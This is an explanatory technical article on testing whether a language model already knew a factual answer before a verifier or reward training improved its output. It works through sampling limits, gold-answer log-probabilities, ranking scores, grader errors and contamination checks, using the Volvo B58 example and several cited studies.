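# Checking whether a language model already held the answer before crediting its verifier

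## What the checks are meant to decide

A large language model answers factual questions from its parameters, the numbers set during training. A verifier is any program, model or person that scores answers for correctness. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers a model has written, and to train the model to write answers that score well. Both uses often raise accuracy. The verifier may have supplied something the model lacked, or the model may have already held the answer and the verifier only brought it out. To tell which, one has to examine the base model, the model before anyone applied the verifier.

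In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the gold (reference) answer is "Volvo Buses", though "Volvo" also counts as correct. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of 0.761 against 0.012 for "Volvo". They also sampled 1,000 answers from the model and scored them with a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. "Volvo" scored 0.080, "BMW Group" 0.065 and "BMW" 0.024. A system that returns the top-scoring sample therefore answers correctly, even though the model's most likely answer is wrong.

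Gemma wrote the word "Volvo", and the classifier only ranked the candidate answers. Even the ranking is partly Gemma's, since the classifier works from Gemma's internal states. A Volvo employee who picked the same word from the same samples would deserve more of the credit, because the employee would be using outside knowledge. The full gold answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples, so no verifier choosing among them could have returned it. When the researchers added it to the list by hand, the classifier ranked it first, with a score of 0.465. This looks like latent recall, in which a model holds an answer that its default output does not show.

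### Tokens, greedy decoding and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and whatever it has written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product over its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

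Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so "Volvo Buses" can be far less likely than "Volvo" even though both name the right firm.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every position, so it gives the same answer every time. Since "BMW" has more than half of the probability, each of its tokens must be the most likely at its position, and greedy decoding returns it. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer when that answer has less than half of the probability. Suppose token A has probability 0.6, split evenly over three continuations, and token B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A and returns an answer with probability 0.2, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. For short factual answers, this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Gekhman and colleagues measured an average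 accuracy across three models of 21.2% with greedy decoding and 22.3% when they took the sampled answer with the highest probability.

Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a thousand draws should contain "BMW" about 760 times and "Volvo" about twelve times. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely. At 0.6, if each name were a single token, odds of about 63 to 1 would become about 1,000 to 1. Some set-ups also exclude unlikely tokens. The common "top-p 0.95" setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so an answer that needs a discarded token cannot appear. A claim that a model "never produced" an answer is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

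### Selecting an answer: best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N answers from the model and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, split the procedure into generation and selection. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is correct, and $A_N(k)$ the chance that the verifier picks a correct answer when $k$ of the N are correct. The success rate is then

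$$S_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}\, A_N(k)$$

The part with $p$ depends on the model, and $A_N(k)$ depends on the verifier. Best-of-N can succeed only when at least one sample is correct, so its success rate cannot exceed the probability of that. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) works out this dependence formally. A verifier that picked at random would have $A_N(k) = k/N$, and the sum would reduce to $p$, the accuracy of one random sample. The verifier can be credited only with the gain over $p$, which comes from selection.

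That can still be worthwhile. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that more samples make a correct answer more likely to appear but no easier to pick out. Reliable selection needs some further signal, such as running the code or checking the proof. A majority vote has no such signal, and in the Volvo case it would return "BMW". Even a fairly good verifier is not always enough. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an upper limit on the share of accepted answers that are correct, $\tau p / (\tau p + f(1-p))$, where $\tau$ is the share of correct answers it accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $p$ is 0.012 and the verifier accepts every correct answer and only one wrong answer in twenty, about four in five of the answers it accepts are still wrong.

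Yano and colleagues show that if wrong answers score lower on average than right ones but their scores vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of samples, N, and then falls. Once N is large, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be wrong. So when best-of-N fails, the verifier may be at fault, and the failure alone isn't evidence that the model lacked the answer.

### Changing the model: reward training

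In reward training, the verifier's scores change the model itself. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic step, in which the model writes several candidate answers to a question, the verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a parameter update makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied this to factual questions that the models answered without reasoning first. On Natural Questions, a standard benchmark, the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter model rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. The models wrote five answers per question, and the training method weighted each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the average of the five. If one answer is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer gets a weight of +2 and each wrong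 one gets −0.5. If all five are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to get around this problem. A group of five would contain an answer as rare as "Volvo" was for Gemma about 6% of the time.

In reward training, too, the verifier only scores the answers that the model writes. But credit is harder to assign than in best-of-N, because the model keeps changing. In best-of-N, the winning answer is one of the samples from the base model. During reward training, a correct answer may first appear after hundreds of updates on other questions have shifted the model's probabilities, and samples taken from the base model beforehand may not include it.

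Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Before training, they sampled 128 answers per question from each model. Among the test questions that a model had failed under greedy decoding and in all 128 samples, the trained model got 6–13% right. Training could not have taught the models these answers directly, because the team had removed every test question about a fact in the training set. They think the facts were in the models but deeply suppressed. That is probably right for many of the facts, but better guessing could explain some of the correct answers, since a model trained on thousands of questions may also learn what sort of name is usually the answer.

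Researchers disagree about whether reward training can also build something that the base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such training learns only from the model's own samples, and they found that base models overtook their trained versions once both had many tries at each problem. By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on a made-up language of symbol-rewriting rules and found that reward training did add new abilities. Before reward training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries per problem. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries, by merging rules it had already learnt into valid shortcuts. A single fact, such as the maker of a bus,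 has few parts to merge, so their result is weaker evidence that training created the answer in such cases.

### Producing, recognising and reaching an answer

"Holding" an answer can mean any of three abilities, which need separate tests. A model produces an answer when it writes that answer in reply to the question. It recognises an answer when it is shown the answer and marks it as correct or ranks it above wrong candidates. It reaches an answer when it writes that answer in reply to some other prompt.

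Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the difference with the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each in the direction of the source text and in reverse. Among the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% in the direct form and 74% in reverse. When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. A likely reason is that the options include "Oasis", so the model can use the link in the direction it learnt. Ruling out wrong options may also help.

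The same experiment shows that whether a model can produce an answer depends on how closely the prompt resembles the text it learnt from. Calderon and colleagues gave each model the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. The strongest models got 95–98% of the facts right in at least one of these forms. Without that context, and without reasoning first, they failed on a quarter to a third of the facts. To succeed on a fact, a model had to answer two wordings of the question in each direction. The models recovered some of the missing facts when they could reason before answering.

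A model can also produce an answer without recognising it. Gemma wrote "Volvo" about once in eighty tries. When the researchers showed it each candidate and asked whether it was correct, it gave the word "True" a probability of 0.926 for "Volvo", lower than the 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.980 for "BMW Group". Writing an answer and judging one are different tasks with different prompts, and ordinary training doesn't force a model's results on the two to agree.

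### Positive results, negative results and misses

A positive result on any of these tests is evidence that the base model already had something that favoured the correct answer. If reward training then makes that answer the default, the verifier gets credit for making it dependable, but the content came from the model. This evidence is only as strong as the margin by which the result beats guessing. The word "Volvo" appears in the question, so a model could copy it without knowing who makes the bus. Guessing gets a four-option question right one time in four. Yue and colleagues concede that even randomly chosen tokens would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of tries.

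A negative result establishes less than a positive one, because it shows only that one check, with its particular wording and number of samples, did not find the answer. At a probability of 0.012 per sample, a run of 128 samples has about a 21% chance of containing no "Volvo", and the check would then miss an answer that Gemma does sometimes write, which is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of the answers a model holds that a check detects. If the model holds 100 answers and the check finds 80, the check's sensitivity is 80% and the other 20 are false negatives. Nobody has an independent list of what a model holds, so researchers have to estimate sensitivity indirectly.

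A claim that a model lacked an answer also needs a stated limit. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as newly solvable only if the base model could not solve it with any number of samples. Almost no problem meets this definition if it is taken literally, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Researchers can instead claim that the answer did not appear within a stated number of samples, at a stated temperature and with a stated prompt.

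The first step is to check the test set, because a missing alternative wording or a weak set of wrong candidates makes every later measurement unreliable. The next step is to measure the probability that the base model gives to the gold answer, which shows whether it could have produced the answer unaided. If that probability is very low, evaluators test whether the model recognises the answer when shown it, and then ask for it in other ways. They can decide what to credit to the verifier only after they estimate how many answers the model already held that all these checks would miss.

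## Choosing the questions, the gold answers and the rival candidates

The questions to audit are those that the system got wrong without the verifier and right with it, because they make up the gain that needs explaining. Finding them requires comparing the two runs question by question. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ProRL, a small model with unusually long reward training, on 433 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They drew 2,048 answers per question before and after training, and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was correct. Both versions solved 75 questions, only the trained version solved another 3, only the base model solved another 26, and neither solved the other 329.

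Overall scores can stay the same despite such changes. Another model in the same study solved 12 of 50 typo-correction tasks before training and 12 afterwards, but it solved only 10 tasks both times.

Wu and colleagues studied whether a model could reach an answer at all, so one success in 2,048 attempts was enough. It makes more sense to audit a verifier by comparing the answers users would get: the base model's ordinary answer, and either the trained model's answer or the one best-of-N selects.

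### Separating real changes from sampling noise

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and training leaves this unchanged. If the evaluator takes one sample before training and one after, the question will go from wrong to right 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and from right to wrong equally often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. He distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. If $A(x, \epsilon)$ is 1 when the model answers question $x$ correctly in run $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, then

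$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

More samples per question reduce only the prediction noise, which is enough to establish whether results on particular questions changed. Estimating how often the verifier helps on questions of this kind also requires accounting for data noise. Resampling can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each answer once need to differ by about 11 percentage points for significance if the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. Wang estimates that 2–4 points are enough when the analysis pairs the results and averages over many answers.

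Both runs need many samples per question. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sorts problems by whether average accuracy rose or fell during reward training. Even with 64 samples from each model and the same true success rate of 40%, chance often produces differences of up to about 17 points. In a test of 3,000 such questions, around 75 would show a larger rise although nothing had changed. Drawing fresh samples for the selected questions removes most of these, because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat.

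Greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny change in the parameters can swap the order of two nearly tied answers. A question can go from wrong to right because the correct answer's probability rose from 0.49 to 0.51.

Evaluators should also count the questions that went from right to wrong. Noise alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so 60 gains beside 50 losses would be weak evidence that the verifier fixed 60 answers. But losses can also be real. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports 33 problems that a model solved early in reward training but not at the end. The researchers gave the final model up to 2,048 more tries at each of these problems and at each of 33 matched problems that it had solved at both points. It solved every matched problem within 64 tries but solved none of the lost ones, even with the full number of tries.

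*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model never solved in 256 tries. Some became solvable during reward training (RLVR), but losses on other problems increasingly offset this gain. The base model may have missed some of the newly solvable problems by chance, so gains also need to be checked against a second set of its samples.

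### Which model and prompt to freeze

For reward training, the base model has to be the exact checkpoint (saved version) from which that training started. ProRL started from a model that had already learnt to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system. Comparing ProRL with the earlier pretrained model would credit the verifier with whatever the imitation added.

The evaluator should also choose the later checkpoint before seeing the results. In one training run that Wu and colleagues tracked, the model was given 256 tries at each of 30 competition problems. It solved 70% of them at the start, 73% at several checkpoints in between and 67% at the end. Picking the best checkpoint instead of the last would turn a net loss of one problem into a net gain of one.

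Both models need the same prompt, sampling settings and rules for extracting the answer. Yang and colleagues told their models to reply with a single entity, as concisely as possible, and drew their 128 samples with the same settings as in training. A shared prompt can still favour the trained model if it has learnt the expected format. On one set of tasks, Wu and colleagues found base-model answers such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. They clarified the instructions and made the extraction more tolerant, which kept better formatting from being counted as new ability.

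Most published tests of factual knowledge use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests after pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues chose them because these are the models people interact with, and Yang and colleagues also started from them. Instruction tuning often includes rewards from human or automated ratings, and this earlier feedback may have enabled the model to produce the answer. A positive result therefore shows that the model held the answer before this particular verifier was used, but not that it held the answer after pretraining alone. Results may also differ for a purely pretrained model, because instruction tuning changes the probabilities that the checks measure.

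### Keeping the audited facts out of training

Reward training can teach a model the answers to its training questions. Yang and colleagues' models went through the training set eight times and wrote five answers per question each time. Each model had 40 chances per question to produce an answer the verifier accepted, and a lucky guess would have earned the same reward as a remembered fact. The audited questions therefore have to come from outside the training set, and even a reworded training question can invalidate the test.

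Yang and colleagues removed test questions that duplicated training questions. They first turned every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test question, they took the ten most similar training questions and kept those with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, then decided whether the two questions asked for the same relation about the same subject. For example, "In what year did the RMS Titanic sink?" and "When did the Titanic go down?" count as the same fact. They dropped a test question if it matched any training question. This removed 310 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 511 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, but only 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

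The procedure has two weak points. A duplicate that scores below 0.8 never reaches the judge. The judge also lets closely related facts through by design, because its instructions treat the author of *Harry Potter* and the creator of Hermione Granger as different facts. Rewarding "J.K. Rowling" on one question might well make the name more likely on the other. A stricter audit could separately report results for test questions that share a gold answer with a training question.

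Probes, small classifiers like the one that ranked the Volvo answers, need the same care, because a probe trained on an audited fact could have learnt the answer from its labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training set and also guarded against reversed facts. For questions about marriage, they made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's parameters, so the probe's training data is the main concern there.

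### Building the candidate set

Some checks ask the model to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so they need candidates of both kinds. These checks work best with questions that have one clear answer and are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues used four kinds of question, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They left out capital cities, because there are only about 200 to guess from, and locations, because a city, a region and a country may all be right.

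The correct candidates should include the gold answer and its aliases, such as "NYC" for "New York City". If the incorrect candidates were random entities of the right type, most would be too easy to reject. A model with no information about an author's marriage could still reject a random name from another century and continent, and would then get a high score without holding the fact.

Wrong answers sampled from the model are harder, because they are the ones it is likely to give. For the Volvo B58 question, for example, Gekhman and colleagues scored the candidates in four ways. All four put "Volvo" above "BMW engines", but only the probe put it above "BMW", the model's most likely wrong answer.

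For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The last samples added little. For one model's answers about authors, the final 200 raised the total probability covered by only 0.003. They discarded about 8% of questions because every sample was correct, which left no wrong answers to compare with the right one.

In 64% of questions, the gold answer never appeared among the samples and was added by hand. Most of these questions had no other correct wording among the samples either, so they would otherwise have had no correct answer to rank. Adding the gold answer makes it possible to test recognition separately from production.

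Rival candidates drawn from one model's mistakes make a test specific to that model, so results from two models with different sets of rivals are not directly comparable. An evaluator comparing the base and trained models should pool the wrong answers from both and use the same set for each. Merging trivial variants also helps, since ten spellings of one wrong name would otherwise count as ten rivals.

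### The ranking scores K and K*

Let $C$ be the correct candidates, $W$ the wrong ones, and $S(q, a)$ the score that some method gives to answer $a$ for question $q$. The score could be the probability of producing the answer, the output of a probe, or P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues define the ranking score K as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

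$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,c) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, though in their experiments they used only one wording to save computation. The stricter score K* is all or nothing:

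$$K^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take an invented question about who makes a certain tractor, with two correct and three wrong candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow & Sons | 0.70 | correct |
| Dunmore | 0.50 | wrong |
| Harrow | 0.40 | correct |
| Kestrel | 0.30 | wrong |
| Pell | 0.10 | wrong |

There are six pairs. "Harrow & Sons" beats all three wrong answers, while "Harrow" beats two and loses to "Dunmore". So K is 5/6, or 0.83, and K* is 0.

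Suppose Dunmore is an old name of the same firm and the grader missed this. Correcting the label gives three correct and two wrong candidates, and the correct ones rank higher in all six pairs. K rises from 0.83 to 1, but K* goes from 0 to 1, which counts as perfect knowledge. The contrast is sharper in a larger set: with 50 wrong candidates instead of three, and Dunmore still the only one out of place, K would rise only from 0.99 to 1, while K* would still go from 0 to 1. The grader can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If Dunmore is really a rival firm and the grader accepts it, the model gets credit for a perfect ranking it didn't achieve.

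K* can also fall when the gold answer is added by hand, because a model may rank its own wording of the answer above every wrong candidate but rank the dataset's wording lower. Gekhman and colleagues found such cases when they used the probability of producing an answer as the score.

K and K* should both be compared with chance. Scoring candidates at random gives an average K of 0.5. With two correct and three wrong candidates, it also has a 1 in 10 chance of giving a K* of 1, so a perfect ranking of a small set is weak evidence of knowledge. With one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, that chance falls to 1 in 101.

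### Grading errors

Exact match, the simplest grader, accepts an answer only if it matches the gold answer's wording after minor clean-up. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. In a check against human labels, Gekhman and colleagues estimated that it accepted only 19–40% of correct answers, depending on the type of question. They therefore used a judge model, Qwen2.5 14B, which was larger than the models under test and from a different family. They prompted it to follow a fixed series of steps, such as checking that both answers named a person and then whether they named the same one.

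To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,080 answers by hand, none of them exact matches. The judge had accepted half of them and rejected the other half, and the researchers reweighted the results to match the full data. Between 91% and 100% of the answers counted as correct were actually correct. The figure was lowest for manufacturers, perhaps because firms have parent companies and divisions. Before grading, the evaluator should decide how specific an answer must be, for example whether "Volvo" is acceptable when the gold answer is "Volvo Buses".

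The hand check gives less information about correct answers that the judge rejected. For questions about marriage, the researchers looked at 135 rejected answers and found no mistakes. But the judge rejected 311,324 answers in all, and finding no mistakes in 135 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.2%. That would be roughly 6,900 correct answers, twice the estimated 3,400 that the judge correctly accepted. The true number is probably far smaller, since most rejected answers plainly name someone else, but one missed alias is enough to flip K*.

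Yang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's on 200 answers, half from before reward training and half from after. The verdicts agreed on 92% of the answers. In all 16 disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people had marked correct, and 11 of those answers came from before training. The number of correct answers out of 100 rose from 56 to 64 by the human labels and from 45 to 59 by the judge's. The samples are small, but they suggest that part of the measured gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade.

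*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows how this can happen. The average graded accuracy is $\tau p + f(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true accuracy and $\tau$ and $f$ are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that the grader accepts.

In Yang and colleagues' sample, $\tau$ was about 0.80 before training and 0.92 after, and $f$ was zero. A model whose true accuracy stayed at 60% would then seem to improve from 48% to 55%. Rule-based graders can be worse. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers the grader rejected were correct.

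False acceptances matter most when there are many samples per question. Yang and colleagues' check included 80 answers that people had marked wrong, too few to rule out a false-acceptance rate of 1%. At that rate, a question with 128 wrong samples would have a 72% chance of having at least one accepted as correct, and the base model would seem to have produced an answer it never did. The audited questions are usually few enough for people to regrade the answers that decide the result: the base model's supposed errors, any rare successes among its samples, and the wrong candidates that outrank the gold answer.

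## Measuring the probability the base model gives the gold answer

A verifier can only select or reward an answer that the model writes, so evaluators should first find out how likely the base model was to write the gold answer. They don't have to draw any samples for this. They give the model the question followed by the gold answer, as if the model had written it, and read the probability of each answer token. A single pass is enough, because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position in the text. The gold log-probability is the sum of the logarithms:

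$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Adding logarithms avoids multiplying many small numbers, which a computer may round to zero. Take the invented tractor question again, now with token probabilities for "Harrow & Sons", one of its correct answers:

| Token | Probability given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 0.01 | −4.61 |
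| & | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Sons | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| end of answer | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The sum is about −5.94, so the model would write exactly this answer about 2.6 times in 1,000. The sum should include the end marker, because without it the probability of the shorter answer "Harrow" would include every longer answer that starts with the same word.

### Raw and length-normalised scores

Raw probability favours short answers, so a common adjustment divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

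$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n} \log P(a \mid q)\right)$$

The normalised score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it favours answers whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose that once it has written "Harrow", the model stops there with probability 0.65. The raw probability is then 0.0065 for "Harrow" and 0.0026 for "Harrow & Sons", so the model writes the long answer less than half as often. After normalisation, however, the short answer scores 0.08 and the long one 0.23.

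Gekhman and colleagues scored the Volvo B58 candidates by both raw and normalised probability. Normalising raised "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, and the ranking score K fell from 0.375 to 0.25. The normalised scores for "BMW" and "Volvo" are the square roots of the raw ones, which suggests that each has two tokens, probably the name and an end marker. If "Volvo Buses" has three tokens, including the end marker, its normalised score of 0.001 corresponds to a raw probability of about one in a billion.

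Only the raw probability measures how often an answer would turn up among samples. For ranking candidates, neither the raw nor the normalised score is always better. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared several scores on 16 multiple-choice test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI model families. For the largest GPT-3 model, normalising raised accuracy from 33.2% to 43.8% on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on another (ARC Easy). Holtzman and colleagues suggest that models may assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which penalises long answers. Length may also correlate roughly with how rare a phrase is in general.

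### The limit on best-of-N

Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is the answer in question. All N samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, and a verifier cannot select an answer that none of the samples contains. So

$$P(\text{selected}) \le 1 - (1-p)^N \le Np$$

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If $p$ is 0.0001 and N is 64, best-of-N returns the answer at most 0.64% of the time, however good the verifier is. For a 50% chance that the answer appears at least once, N would have to be $\log 0.5 / \log 0.9999$, or about 6,900.

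Adding up these limits over all the questions in a test gives a ceiling on the average number of times best-of-N can return such answers. With 10,000 questions at $p = 0.0001$ and 64 samples each, the ceiling is about 64. If best-of-N returned the answer 500 times, the measurement would almost certainly be wrong. The evaluator may have used a different prompt or temperature, or left out a wording that the grader accepts. The sum has to include the questions on which best-of-N failed, because all the lucky draws are among its successes.

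The limit doesn't carry over to reward training, because updates on other questions can raise $p$ itself.

### What an empty run of samples shows

Not every developer gives outsiders access to token probabilities, and without them evaluators have to estimate $p$ by sampling. Suppose that none of $n$ samples is correct. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such an empty run would happen 5% of the time:

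$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n samples gives the gold answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of that answer is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The limit is therefore 2.3% after 128 samples without the gold answer, and 0.3% after 1,000.

At the upper limit of 2.3%, 64 fresh samples would contain the gold answer about 78% of the time. An evaluator who drew 128 samples without finding the answer would therefore be seriously mistaken to conclude that the model couldn't have supplied it to a best-of-64 run. To put an upper limit of 1% on the chance that 64 samples contain the answer, the evaluator would need to draw about 19,000 samples without finding it.

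The limit also applies to individual questions. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2.3% on each of 1,000 questions, about 50 of them will have no correct answer among 128 samples. Yang and colleagues' models failed some questions in all 128 samples but answered them correctly after reward training, and some of these may have been of this kind. The gold log-probability would help separate such questions from those where the base model's chance was one in a million.

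A model that gives the gold answer a very low probability will hardly ever write it, but may still recognise it. Gekhman and colleagues counted the questions on which 1,000 samples contained no correct answer, the gold answer had a probability below 0.01, and their probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. These made up 7.2% of questions on average. The probability condition added little, since 1,000 samples without a correct answer already imply a probability of at most 0.003.

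### The same arithmetic in research on memorised text

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, wanted to know how many tries a user would need to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability $p_z$ that it would continue with exactly the next 50. In their definition, a passage is $(n, p)$-extractable if $n$ tries produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more:

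$$1 - (1-p_z)^n \ge p \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The left-hand side is the best-of-N limit, with the passage in place of the gold answer. To check that a single pass can replace sampling, they also drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The results matched the single-pass calculation.

In their experiments, greedy decoding missed many passages that sampling recovered. A model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from its training data under greedy decoding, and 9.04% with sampling and enough tries. In one passage, a different model's first choice matched the training text at every position except one, where the correct token was its second choice. Greedy decoding took the first choice there and never returned to the training text, although sampling would have reproduced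 the whole passage 16.2% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the measure to books and states that it should produce fewer false negatives than greedy decoding, for the same reason.

Greedy decoding can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding. But when Hayes and colleagues used the models' probabilities to calculate how many emails each would reproduce in a given number of tries, Pythia 1B came out lower at every number. An evaluator who wants to know which of two base models was closer to holding an answer should therefore compare the probabilities they give it.

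### Several wordings for one answer

A 50-token passage has one correct form, but a factual answer usually has several, and the model's probability is split among them. Suppose a model gives the gold string a probability of 0.02, three accepted aliases 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and the most likely wrong answer 0.09. Each correct wording is less likely than the wrong answer, but together they have a probability of 0.11. An evaluator who measured only the gold string would expect one sample in 50 to be correct, when about one in nine would be. With 64 samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 73% at a probability of 0.02 and 99.9% at 0.11.

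In this case, a verifier with no knowledge of the subject could improve the result if it had enough samples, by grouping synonyms and picking the largest group. But the wrong answer may have other wordings too. If those add 0.04 to its probability, the wrong answer leads again with 0.13, so the evaluator has to add up the wordings of both answers.

The Volvo question is a more extreme case. An evaluator who checked only the probability of the gold string, "Volvo Buses", would report that Gemma had almost no chance of answering correctly, although it writes "Volvo" about once in eighty tries.

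Holtzman and colleagues called this problem surface form competition. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" as the correct option. A model may prefer "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, and this leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath". They corrected for it by dividing each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral prompt:

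$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

For the sentence "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". The corrected score therefore doesn't penalise a phrase for being rare everywhere. It won or tied on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. However, it did much worse than the length-normalised score on HellaSwag, where the model picks a continuation for a passage. The corrected score is useful for ranking, but it is not a probability, so it cannot replace $p$ in the best-of-N limit.

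The evidence that competition between wordings causes the problem is weaker than the evidence that the correction helps. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions of one test, so that the model scored the same sentence after different openings and the wordings could not compete. They report that raw probability did better on this version, but in their results accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three.

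Competition can also sometimes be ruled out. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings cannot change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For the Volvo question, "BMW" leads "Volvo" by 0.749, and all other answers together have 0.227, so "BMW" would still be ahead even if all of them were correct wordings.

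### How much wording matters in recent models

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the correct wordings had when a model answered wrongly. They added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted wordings at the position where the answer begins. In their example, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "C" and "St" have probabilities of 0.244, 0.131 and 0.115, but greedy decoding picks "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which has 0.312. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families. In 16–47% of the wrong answers to short questions, the correct first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. The share was highest in the largest models.

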